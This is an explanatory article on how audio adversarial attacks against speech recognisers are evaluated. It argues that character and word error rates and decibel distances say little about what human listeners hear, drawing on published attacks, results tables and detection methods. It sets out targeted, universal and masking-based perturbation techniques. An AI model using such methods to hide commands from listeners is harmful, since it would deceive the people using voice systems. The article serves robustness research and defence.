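# Character error rate and human hearing in the evaluation of audio adversarial examples

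## What an attack on a speech recogniser changes, and for whom

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered to make a speech recogniser, a model that turns recorded speech into text, output the wrong words. The attacker hopes that listeners will notice nothing. The change to the recording, such as an added signal, is called the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They took 100 short recordings of people reading aloud and picked ten false transcripts for each. For every pair, they found a faint noise that made DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser of the time, output exactly the false transcript.

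That definition covers both what the recogniser transcribes and what people hear. Anyone who has the recogniser can check its transcription in seconds by running it on the altered file and comparing transcripts. Checking what people hear requires listeners, who cost money and disagree with one another, so papers often rely on a proxy. How good a proxy can be depends on what information the recogniser and the human ear each take from a sound.

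### From sound to text

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement, or sample, to a whole number. These numbers form the waveform. Each cycle of a wave needs at least two samples, so a recording can hold no frequency above half its sampling rate (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Microphone speech often has 16,000 samples a second, which limits it to frequencies below 8,000 hertz (cycles per second). Telephone networks carry only frequencies below 4,000 hertz.

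*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps for Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI that serves as the example here. Whisper cuts the waveform into 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. A Fourier transform then calculates how strong each frequency is within a frame. These strengths make up a spectrum, and the spectra arranged in time order make up a spectrogram.

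Whisper then applies 80 mel filters, each of which adds up the energy in one frequency band. The mel is a unit of pitch, defined so that steps of equal size in mels sound equal to a listener. The formula in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook is m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 hertz covers about 64 mels, while going from 7,000 to 7,100 covers about 15. The filters follow this scale, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Taking the logarithm of each sum gives the "log-mel" features, which represent each second of speech, originally 16,000 numbers, as 100 frames of 80 numbers.

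Older recognisers such as DeepSpeech also applied a cosine transform to the log-mel values to get cepstral coefficients, and kept only those that describe the broad shape of the spectrum. Other designs use fewer hand-designed steps. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes wav2vec 2.0, which takes the raw waveform as input and learns its own filters.

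The features then go into the neural network. Whisper's encoder passes them through two convolution layers, which combine neighbouring frames, and then through a stack of Transformer layers, which can relate any moment of the clip to any other. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for every moment. In the largest Whisper model, each list has 1,280 entries. A decoder then generates the text piece by piece, using the encoder's output and the text so far to assign probabilities to the possible next pieces. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a recording that a model rates 90% "lock", 7% "look" and 3% "lokk". The transcript stays the same until a perturbation pushes "lock" out of first place, so the activations may shift a good deal without changing a letter.

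Researchers use the term *feature space* for any of these representations, from the cepstral coefficients to the last encoder layer. The numbers in a representation are treated as coordinates, so each sound is a point, and two sounds can be close together or far apart. The distance between them is specific to one model and one stage of its processing.

### What the machine drops and what it keeps

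The early stages of a recogniser imitate human hearing only coarsely. People hear from about 20 to 20,000 hertz, but *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023) notes that recognisers typically filter out everything above 8,000. A whistle at 12,000 hertz may therefore annoy listeners without reaching the model. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025) cites earlier studies in which removing everything above 4,000 hertz reduced intelligibility by only about 10%. So people can hear a great deal that they do not need in order to understand speech.

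Feature extraction also discards phase, the timing of each wave within its cycle. It uses only the magnitudes, according to the teaching notes *Speech Recognition Course*. The ear is not very sensitive to phase either, but it can hear differences that the cepstral step removes. *Mobility Enhancement for Elderly* (2014) shows that zeroing the higher cepstral coefficients smooths away the ripple that the vibrating vocal folds leave in the spectrum. The spacing of that ripple carries the pitch of the voice, so a listener may plainly hear a voice rise in pitch while a recogniser of this type retains little sign of it.

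People can hear all of these things, but the model does not detect them. An attacker wants changes that the model detects and people do not hear, and the same pipeline allows them. Because of the logarithm, doubling the energy in a band changes its value by the same amount whether the band was almost silent or loud. A person may well miss the doubling in the faint band, because a louder sound at a nearby frequency can hide a quieter one. *A Full Frequency Masking Vocoder for Legal Eavesdropping Conversation Recording* (2015) describes this effect, which is known as masking. The log-mel computation does not reproduce it, so the network receives a number for every band, whatever the neighbouring bands contain.

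Training adds further mismatches between models and human listeners. Radford and colleagues warn that a model can score well by exploiting quirks of its dataset "that humans are oblivious to". Their example comes from image recognition, so it gives reason to suspect the same of speech models but does not show it. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises more direct evidence from experiments by Feather and colleagues in 2023. They synthesised sounds that reproduced the activations of a spoken word at a chosen layer of a model, and asked people which of 793 words they heard. People's accuracy collapsed for sounds that matched a deep layer. They did not hear these sounds as words, even though the model's activations at that layer were practically the same as for the original word. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, and it gives good reason not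 to treat a small distance in feature space as a small difference to the ear.

### Kinds of attack

An attacker wants one particular transcript in a *targeted* attack, but will accept any wrong one in an *untargeted* attack. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, the recording is of the word "lock". A targeted attacker may want it transcribed as "open", while an untargeted attacker would accept anything except "lock". Turning "lock" into "clock" is probably easier than turning it into "open".

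An untargeted attack can succeed without achieving much. Carlini and Wagner remark that getting a recogniser to misspell "test sentence" as "test sentense" hardly helps anyone. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) likewise points out that misspellings and stray words can raise the error rate while most of the meaning survives.

Most attacks compute a fresh perturbation for each recording. A *universal* perturbation is a single signal that the attacker can add to any recording. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) used 5,000 training recordings to build one about nine seconds long, which also made DeepSpeech fail on most recordings not used to build it. Random noise with the same peak level caused far fewer failures, so loudness alone does not explain the effect.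 A universal perturbation can also be targeted, so that every recording is transcribed as the same chosen phrase. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) notes that some researchers use "universal" differently, for an example that fools many different recognisers.

DeepSpeech is now obsolete, but speech recognisers are still vulnerable to attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack on 100 English utterances in which the researchers played the altered audio through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it on smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was still 78%.

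### How loud is a perturbation?

Papers give the strength of a perturbation in decibels, which express ratios on a logarithmic scale. Ten decibels means ten times the power, 20 a hundred times, and 30 a thousand times. Absolute sound levels are measured relative to roughly the faintest sound a person can hear, which is set at 0 decibels. A quiet room is about 30 decibels and ordinary conversation about 60. Perceived loudness grows much more slowly than power. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a sound needs eight times the intensity, about 9 decibels more, to seem twice as loud.

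For adversarial examples, the reference is the recording itself. Carlini and Wagner report an average of −31 decibels, which means that the highest peak of the perturbation was about 3% as high as the highest peak of the speech. They liken this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The comparison is helpful but less reassuring than it looks, because people in a quiet room do hear the ventilation once the talking stops. *TransferBreaker* (2026) uses perturbations with about 1/500 of the energy of the speech and, based on computed scores, describes them as possibly "faintly audible during pauses". Some perturbations are also much louder than the average. Carlini and Wagner's ranged from about −45 to −15 decibels, and at −15 the highest peak of the perturbation is 18% as high as that of the speech.

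### Four questions about one clip, and a weaker one

Given a recording and an altered copy, we can ask whether the recogniser's output changed, whether the signal changed, whether a listener can hear the change, and whether the listener still understands the words. A change is *detectable* if listeners can tell the copy from the original more often than by chance, and the speech is *intelligible* if they can still write down or identify what the speaker said.

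A weaker requirement than imperceptibility is that the altered copy not sound suspicious. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) study systems that identify speakers by voice. They call a clip *plausible* if people trained to spot abnormal inputs think it could have come from a natural source, such as a noisy phone line. A clip with an imperceptible perturbation is always plausible, but a plausible clip may hiss audibly. Travers and colleagues think plausibility is usually all an attacker needs. They add that nobody can fully verify imperceptibility, since a proof would have to cover every listener, volume setting, pair of headphones and background noise.

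An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A woman records a voice note on her phone, saying, "Wait for me by the north gate." The recogniser transcribes the original correctly, but it happens to transcribe four of six altered copies as the same wrong sentence, "Wait for me by the fort today."

| Altered copy | Transcript changes | Signal changes | Listener hears it | Words still clear | Sounds ordinary |
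|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample moved by the smallest possible step | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Whistle at 12,000 hertz | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Very faint computed perturbation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Stronger perturbation, like microphone hiss | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Perturbation hidden in added pop music | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lorry passing close to the phone | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

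Any score that compares transcripts is the same for the last four copies. Only the very faint perturbation fits the usual description of an adversarial example. The copies with hiss and with music are also attacks, but people can hear the added sound. The copy with the lorry is a bad recording rather than an attack, because the noise drowns out the sentence for people as well as for the recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as making a recogniser and a human transcribe the same audio differently, and the lorry creates no such difference.

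Recognisers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists word error rates from around 2023 and 2024, ranging from 1.4% on clean audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A wrong transcript of a dinner party is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the same recogniser transcribed the unaltered recording correctly.

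The opposite failure also occurs. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists work by Carlini and others that turned spoken commands into sounds that people could hear but not understand, and that were still aimed at recognisers.

Human listeners can also notice an alteration and still understand the words. *GhostWord* (2026) describes an attack that plants altered words in a recogniser's training data. Twenty people heard 50 such clips and tried to pick out the altered word from three candidates, with "none" as a fourth answer. They were right 42.4% of the time, and they rated the word clear or understandable in almost 95% of cases. The paper treats 42.4% as only modestly above guessing, but random choice among four answers would give 25%, so the listeners were hearing some sign of the alteration.

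*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measured both how often an attack misled a model and how well people heard it. The attack mixes extra speech into the soundtrack of a video that the model answers questions about. At the lowest volume reported, the 16 participants failed to notice the voice in 77.3% of ratings and never understood all its words, while the attack succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% when the voice was muted. At a higher volume, participants noticed the voice in 69.6% of ratings and understood all of it in 4.3%, and the attack succeeded 32.3% of the time. Between these two volumes, noticing increased far more than full understanding or attack success.

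### When a changed transcript is evidence about hearing

A change in a recogniser's output can be taken as evidence that people hear no change only if something links the two, such as a demonstration that listeners consistently miss perturbations of the same kind, at the same level, in similar recordings. The four identical transcripts in the table show that the change in output is not enough on its own.

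An early attempt to judge audibility from a decibel figure did not hold up well. Carlini and Wagner granted that their loudness measure might be imperfect but maintained that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible, and they called their own "nearly inaudible". A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. They designed new perturbations around auditory masking and tested them with human listeners.

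*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) used an automatic quality score because it "eliminates the need for human listening tests". *Beyond Waveform Robustness* supports its claim of imperceptibility with the spectrogram of one representative clip, which has a correlation of 0.97 with that of the original. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) asked listeners to rate the quality of its altered audio. The average was 3.01, just above the 3 that the paper treats as the limit of acceptable noise. Its stated aim was a usable recording "rather than true imperceptibility".

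## Character error rate as the score of an attack

Papers on attacks nearly always report the damage to the transcript before anything about the sound. They usually measure that damage with the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER), which engineers also use to compare recognisers when no attack is involved.

### Counting edits

To compute a CER, a program finds the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one transcript into another. This number is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. The program then divides it by the length of the reference transcript:

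CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of characters in the reference, including spaces.

An error that reverses a command can have a lower CER than errors that do not. If a recogniser transcribes "turn on the light" as "turn off the light", changing the "n" to "f" and adding another "f" takes two edits. The reference has 17 characters, so the CER is 2/17, or about 0.12. Transcribing "open the door" as "open the store" takes three edits over 13 characters, which gives about 0.23. Transcribing "no" as "nothing" takes five insertions over two characters, which gives 2.5.

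The edits in such short phrases are easy to count by eye. For longer texts, the program fills in a grid in which cell d(i, j) holds the fewest edits that turn the first i characters of one text into the first j characters of the other. This is the smallest of three numbers: d(i−1, j) + 1 for a deletion, d(i, j−1) + 1 for an insertion, and d(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two current characters differ. The last cell holds the edit distance.

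The CER can exceed 1 only if there are insertions. Each substitution or deletion uses up one character of the reference, so these two kinds of edit cannot add up to more than N. If the recogniser outputs nothing, for example, the CER is exactly 1. *TransferBreaker*, which lists WERs of up to 171%, attributes values over 100% to "insertion/deletion errors", but deletions alone could never produce them.

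WER is calculated the same way, but with words instead of characters. The three examples have WERs of 25%, 33% and 100%. CER makes finer distinctions. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* gives the example of "word" transcribed as "wood" or as "mode". Both transcriptions have a WER of 100%, but their CERs are 25% and 75%.

The method of averaging can also change the result. Suppose a test set has two clips, and "no" becomes "nothing" while "turn on the light" is transcribed correctly. The mean of the two CERs is 1.25, but pooling all edits and characters gives 5/19, or 0.26. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a WER for its strongest attack of 35.6% when errors are pooled and 49.6% when averaged over sentences. The attack disturbs three seconds of each recording, which is most of a short sentence but only part of a long one.

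Neither score takes meaning into account. One known limit of WER, listed in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026), is that an error that ruins comprehension counts as much as a harmless one. Scores designed to account for meaning can also fail. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) discard function words such as "the" and "on" and calculate the share of the remaining words that appear in the transcript. For "turn on the light", the remaining words are "turn" and "light". Both appear in "turn off the light", so this score registers no change of meaning.

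### Which transcript is the reference?

Papers on attacks use three different references in the formula: the true transcript, the clean output (the recogniser's transcript of the unaltered recording), and the transcript the attacker wants.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues point out that an accent or speaking style alone can make a recogniser transcribe "turn on the light" as "turn on the night". Suppose this happens with an unaltered recording. An attacker who wants "turn off the light" then adds a perturbation, and the recogniser outputs "turn off the night".

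| Reference | Text of the reference | Edits | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| True transcript | turn on the light | 3 | 3/17 ≈ 0.18 |
| Clean output | turn on the night | 2 | 2/17 ≈ 0.12 |
| Attacker's target | turn off the light | 1 | 1/18 ≈ 0.06 |

The CER against the true transcript measures the recogniser's total error on the altered recording, including any errors it already made on the clean one. The CER against the recogniser's output on the clean recording measures only what the perturbation changed, whether or not that output was correct. The CER against the target measures how much the output still differs from the text the attacker wants, so a low value means a strong attack.

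*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) follows a common convention. It scores untargeted attacks by WER against the true transcript, where a higher WER means a stronger attack, and targeted attacks by WER against the target sentence, where a lower WER means a stronger attack. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) uses a single formula with both references. The defence in that paper should give a low WER on ordinary recordings, measured against the true transcript, and a high WER on attacked recordings, measured against the attacker's text. A WER of 90% may therefore mean that the recogniser performed well or badly, depending on the reference.

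Some researchers still compare the output with the true transcript but subtract the errors the recogniser makes on clean audio. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports both the WER on attacked audio and its increase over the WER on clean audio. Xie and colleagues do the same when they compare datasets, since their recogniser has a WER of about 26% on one clean dataset and 2% on another. However, subtraction can hide changes. If the clean audio yields "turn on the night" and the altered audio yields "turn on the fight", both are one edit away from the true transcript, so the increase is zero even though the perturbation changed the output.

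Researchers also have to decide how large a change counts as a success. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) accepts any WER above zero relative to the original transcript. Neekhara and colleagues require a CER above 0.5 against the clean output for their universal perturbation. *SUAD* (2025) sets the threshold at 0.7 for a universal perturbation used as a defence, to scramble commands injected into a voice assistant. For targeted attacks, *Imperio* (2019) accepts only a WER of 0% against the target. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) also requires a perfect match, and its researchers play and re-record each attack ten times to measure how often it achieves one.

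Under these rules, turning "on" into "off" counts as a success in *Catch Me If You Can*, a failure for Neekhara and colleagues, and a complete success for a targeted attack whose goal was "off". Success rates from papers with different rules are therefore not comparable, even leaving aside how the audio sounds.

### Neekhara and colleagues' results

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Neekhara and colleagues attacked in 2019, is now outdated, but their experiment is still one of the clearest cases for working out what CER can show. They used recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and added each finished perturbation both to the training recordings and to a separate test set.

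They chose a threshold of 0.5 to make the task hard, since the transcript had to be so damaged that a reader could not work out the original from it. They also used this threshold to build the perturbation. The algorithm went through the training recordings one at a time, and whenever DeepSpeech's CER on a recording was still below 0.5, it adjusted the perturbation until the CER reached the threshold. It then trimmed any peaks over a fixed limit. The researchers therefore optimised the perturbation for the same score they later reported, on the same recogniser.

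They repeated this with five peak limits. At four of them, they also tested the perturbations built for DeepSpeech on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different network design. Relative loudness again compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's, here averaged over the test set.

| Relative loudness | DeepSpeech: success | DeepSpeech: mean CER | WaveNet: success | WaveNet: mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
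| −41.86 dB | 56.13% | 0.64 | no result given | no result given |
| −38.34 dB | 72.49% | 0.82 | 26.97% | 0.37 |
| −35.84 dB | 80.47% | 0.95 | 31.18% | 0.40 |
| −32.32 dB | 89.06% | 1.11 | 42.05% | 0.47 |
| −29.82 dB | 88.24% | 1.07 | 63.28% | 0.60 |

On DeepSpeech, the success rate rises from 56% to 89% as the perturbation gets about 10 decibels louder, and then falls slightly. The mean CER exceeds 1 at the two loudest settings, so for some recordings the recogniser must have output more text than it did for the clean version.

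The original may still be recoverable when the CER is above 0.5. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* gives an example from an untargeted attack on another recogniser. The speaker said, "I really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said." The output begins "and but martha and his wife's rather planted with", but it keeps "himself" and "better" and ends correctly with "anything else he said". Its WER is 123%, and its CER is at least 0.64 because the output is 46 characters longer than the 72-character reference. Under the rule of Neekhara and colleagues, this would be a clear success, even though the output keeps six of the 13 original words.

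Neekhara and colleagues highlight the smallest limit when comparing their perturbation with the matched-noise control, which is random noise of the same peak level. They report a 65% success rate for the perturbation at that limit, but their table gives 57.46% for the training recordings and 56.13% for the test recordings, and they do not explain the difference. The noise succeeded far less often than the perturbation, whichever figure is used.

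One weakness of this control is that the noise and the perturbation could have had the same peak but rather different power. Noise drawn evenly between two limits has an average power 4.8 decibels below that of a signal that always stays at the limits, and a computed perturbation may stay close to its limits. Xie and colleagues matched the power instead. When they added white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the WER of wav2vec 2.0 stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its value on clean recordings. Their strongest attack had the same power and raised the WER from 2% to almost 36%.

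Neither control shows what people hear. Neekhara and colleagues describe their perturbation as "quasi-imperceptible" and put sound examples online, but they report no listening test. They support the description by repeating Carlini and Wagner's quiet-room comparison for −32 decibels.

### The same sound and two recognisers

The WaveNet columns make it possible to test whether CER could serve as a measure of audibility. The argument goes like this:

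1. Whether a listener can hear a perturbation depends on the original recording, the altered recording, the playback and the listener. It does not depend on which recogniser later processes the file.
2. A measure of audibility should therefore give the same result for the same pair of recordings, whichever recogniser someone has installed.
3. At −38.34 decibels, Neekhara and colleagues gave the same altered recordings to both recognisers. The attack succeeded on 72.49% of them with DeepSpeech and on 26.97% with WaveNet, and the mean CERs were 0.82 and 0.37.
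4. So CER describes a pair consisting of a recogniser and a sound. It cannot by itself measure how audible the change is.

Neither the comparison nor a success rate of 72% or 27% shows whether people could hear the perturbation.

Each recogniser's CER is measured against its own clean output, which makes the score depend even more on the recogniser. The order of perturbations by CER also differs between the recognisers. In the last two rows of the table, from −32.32 to −29.82 decibels, the mean CER falls from 1.11 to 1.07 on DeepSpeech but rises from 0.47 to 0.60 on WaveNet. Someone who took a higher CER on DeepSpeech to mean a more audible perturbation would pick the quieter of the two.

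Newer systems agree no more closely than DeepSpeech and the WaveNet recogniser, which are old and very different from each other. Xie and colleagues built perturbations against wav2vec 2.0 and then gave the same audio to two other recognisers, always at 20 decibels. At their strongest setting, the WER was 35.63% on wav2vec 2.0, 19.05% on HuBERT, which has a similar design, and 4.90% on the small version of Whisper. Whisper's WER on the clean recordings was already about 4%, so the attack hardly affected it. The researchers suggest that Whisper can use the undisturbed speech around the perturbation to correct its errors.

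*TransferBreaker* reports results for the same altered Polish recordings on four versions of medium-sized Whisper, all with the same design. The perturbations are at least 27 decibels below the speech and were computed against the public version.

| Version of Whisper | CER, clean recordings | CER, altered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | 5.9% | 83.2% |
| After further training on Polish | 2.7% | 46.0% |
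| After standard training against attacks | 4.2% | 22.5% |
| After the paper's own defence | 3.8% | 9.7% |

Retraining the model lowers the CER from 83.2% to 9.7%, although the recordings don't change. The CER therefore depends on the model and doesn't measure how the recordings sound to people.

Averaging the character error rate over many recognisers would give a steadier score, but it would still depend on which recognisers were included. The perturbations of Xie and colleagues would look powerful if the average covered wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but almost harmless if it covered several versions of Whisper.

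### Loudness and error rate rising together

CER may still be a rough guide to audibility as long as the attack and the recogniser stay the same. On DeepSpeech, both the success rate and the mean CER rise with loudness over four of the five settings, and on WaveNet they rise over all four. Louder perturbations are generally easier to hear, so CER should tend to rise with audibility for a given attack and recogniser.

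This is correct, but it doesn't help to show that an attack combines a high CER with an inaudible perturbation. If CER and loudness rise together, a higher CER is a reason to expect a *more* audible perturbation. The relationship also adds little because researchers can calculate loudness directly from the recording and the perturbation, and they still need listeners to find out which loudness people can hear.

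The relation also does not hold across different attacks. At 20 decibels, with the same recogniser and recordings, Xie and colleagues measured a WER of about 2% for white noise, 17% for a universal perturbation and 36% for their own attack. A WER of 17% could therefore come from a universal perturbation at this level or from a weaker version of their attack, and a reader could not tell from the WER alone which it was or how it sounded.

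Adjusting the settings of a single attack can even reverse the relation. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* increased the weight of a term that makes the perturbation quieter and less obvious to the ear. The researchers expected this to weaken the attack, but it became more effective. The computation also needed many more steps at the higher weight, which may partly explain the result. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a similar pattern after removing the constraints meant to keep the audio sounding natural. The WER went down and a computed score of sound quality got worse, so the audio was apparently worse for people and also less effective against the recogniser.

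An attack can have a very high success rate with a perturbation that nobody could miss. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* states that imperceptibility was not a concern, and most of its experiments let the perturbation get as loud as the audio format allows. One of its four-second perturbations made a recogniser output "thank you" for almost 99% of recordings, whatever the speaker had said. The perturbation's peak was about as high as that of the speech itself. Judged by success rate alone, this attack would look better than any of those by Neekhara and colleagues.

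CER is more informative as a curve plotted against perturbation strength than as a single figure. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* plots WER against signal-to-noise ratio for the attacks whose strength the researchers could vary. Such a curve shows how strong a perturbation has to be before a particular recogniser fails. If listeners judge recordings from several points on the curve, their judgements can be compared with the error rates for the same recordings.

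### Comparing transcripts to detect an attack

Disagreement between transcripts has another use, in which no one needs the original recording. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, run a recogniser C on the incoming audio x and again on a processed copy g(x). If the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold t, the system treats the audio as an attack:

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

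The processing may lower the sampling rate and raise it again, round the samples more coarsely, or reduce the sound to a mel spectrogram and rebuild a waveform from that. It is meant to disrupt a finely tuned perturbation while leaving ordinary speech recognisable. DeepSpeech transcribed one altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After the researchers rebuilt the waveform from its mel spectrogram, DeepSpeech output "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about", which is the original sentence with one letter missing.

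Hussain and colleagues use a different formula from the one in the 2019 paper, although the two groups of authors overlap. They divide the edit distance by the length of the *longer* transcript:

CER(x, y) = EditDistance(x, y) / max(length(x), length(y))

In this formula, x and y are the two transcripts. The result cannot exceed 1, and comparing "no" with "nothing" gives 5/7, about 0.71, instead of 2.5. The order of the transcripts doesn't affect the result, which suits a detector because neither of its two transcripts is the reference.

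The change in formula can alter whether an attack counts as a success at the same threshold. Suppose the clean output has 12 characters, the altered output has 18, and eight edits separate them. The older formula gives 8/12, or 0.67, which is a success at a threshold of 0.5. The newer one gives 8/18, or 0.44, which is a failure. Hussain and colleagues repeated the universal attack and report 81% success at the loudest of the 2019 settings, by what they call the same criterion, compared with 88.24% for Neekhara and colleagues. The formula may account for part of the gap, but the newer experiment also built its perturbation from 100 recordings instead of 5,000, so comparing the two percentages does not isolate the formula's effect.

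The method detected attacks well when the attackers did not know about it. Hussain and colleagues tried five kinds of processing, which correctly classified between 95% and 100% of recordings as attacked or ordinary for three targeted attacks, and between 83% and 92% for the universal one. Universal perturbations are harder to catch because they garble the original sentence instead of replacing it with an entirely different one.

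The disagreement measures how unstable the recogniser's output is, which has no fixed relation to what people hear. Qin and colleagues designed one of the targeted attacks around auditory masking, to make it as hard to hear as possible. Yet it was among the easiest attacks for the detector, which was right every time with four of the five kinds of processing and 99% of the time with the other.

With ordinary recordings the reverse happens, and people would hear a large change where the CER is small. One kind of processing rounds every sample to one of 64 levels, which should add an obvious hiss. Another rebuilds the voice from random noise instead of the pulses of the vocal folds, which should make it sound whispered. Yet the detector can work only if this processing leaves the recogniser's transcripts of normal speech mostly unchanged, which means a small CER.

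### What recent papers report next to the score

Researchers have long measured damage to the transcript separately from audibility. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used WER against the attacker's text and a different measure for audible noise. *Dompteur* (2021) states that WER "can only measure the success of an adversarial example in fooling an ASR system", and adds a signal-to-noise ratio to judge how conspicuous the perturbation is.

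*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) keeps the two apart in the same way. The attack makes noise-removal software output different speech, chosen by the attacker. The researchers use recognisers only to check whether the words in the output are the attacker's. They average the WER over five versions of Whisper "for stability", which is sensible because the score can vary a lot from one recogniser to another.

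Among papers from 2025 and 2026, the evidence about the sound varies more than the transcript score does:

| Paper | Score for the transcript | Evidence about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* | WER against the attacker's speech | Signal-to-noise ratio, computed quality and intelligibility scores |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | WER | Computed quality score, spectrogram of one clip |
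| Xie and colleagues | WER against the true transcript | Signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, no listeners |
| *TransferBreaker* | WER and CER against the true transcript | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, computed scores |
| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues | Share of content words that survive | Ratings by people |

*GhostWord* also used listeners, in the 20-person test described in the previous section. The other papers rely on a number computed from the audio as evidence that the audible change is small.

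Ratings collected by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues show that a transcript score can fail to reflect large differences in audio quality. They compared four ways of making Whisper fail. One changes the pronunciation inside a speech synthesiser, one blends the recording with random noise, one varies features such as rhythm and intonation, and one computes a perturbation with full access to the model. All four succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases, so their success rates barely distinguish them. On average, people rated the technical quality of the unaltered speech at 4.92. The synthesiser method received 4.81, and the other three received between 1.24 and 3.73.

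## Distances in the waveform and in the model's features

Researchers who don't test with human listeners usually report a distance, which measures how much the altered recording differs from the original. They compute it from either the waveform's samples or the features inside a model. Unlike a character error rate, a waveform distance is the same whichever recogniser processes the file. But people don't hear by subtracting one waveform from another, so researchers still have to show how the distance relates to what people hear.

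### Three formulas and a click

Let x be the recording, δ the perturbation and i the position of a sample. The *maximum norm* is the height of the perturbation's highest peak, whether above or below zero:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Many recordings store each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and attackers often set a limit for the maximum norm on that scale. The relative loudness that Carlini and Wagner reported is the gap between the two highest peaks:

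dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses every sample instead of one peak from each signal:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²)

Suppose the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 250. The ratio is 0.025, so the relative loudness is about −32 decibels. The SNR can be much lower than 32 decibels, because speech peaks far above its average level. If the root mean square of this recording (the square root of its average power) is 1,500, random noise spread evenly between −250 and 250 gives an SNR of 20.3 decibels. A perturbation that jumps between the two limits gives 15.6 decibels.

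The speaker's ring might tap the microphone during a three-second clip, making a click that lasts one millisecond and has sample values as high as 30,000.

| Measure | Without the click | With the click |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm of the perturbation | 250 | 250 |
| Relative loudness | −32.0 dB | −41.6 dB |
| SNR, for evenly spread noise | 20.3 dB | 20.9 dB |

The relative loudness improves by more than 9 decibels, although the perturbation is exactly as loud as before. A listener would hear the perturbation just as well, except at the instant of the click.

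The SNR hardly changes, but it averages over the whole clip, so a perturbation lasting a tenth of a second can have the same SNR as one spread over three seconds, even though it is 30 times as powerful while it lasts. The SNR also counts every change to the waveform as noise, including a change in volume. Turning the recording up by 10% gives an SNR of exactly 20 decibels, the level at which Xie and colleagues ran their attacks, but a listener would hear only a slightly louder voice.

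### Where −32 decibels came from

Carlini and Wagner took the maximum norm from research on images, where it measures the largest change to any pixel. They noted that researchers disputed the choice of norm even for images.

Their average of −31 decibels was the size of the perturbation their attack needed, not a threshold of hearing. The comparison with a quiet room was made afterwards to put that figure into everyday terms. In the same paper, an improved method lowered the average to −38 decibels, but its results were reliable only with a simpler way of reading text out of the recogniser. Making classical music transcribe as speech required −20 decibels, and embedding 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, required −18.

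Later papers reused the comparison with their own numbers. Neekhara and colleagues applied it to −32 decibels. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) applied it to −33.96, and cited an earlier study for the view that such a level is "quasi-imperceptible". In 2021, Hussain and colleagues returned to −31. The difference in loudness between a room and a voice does vary by a few decibels, but a comparison that fits each new result this easily excludes few distortion levels.

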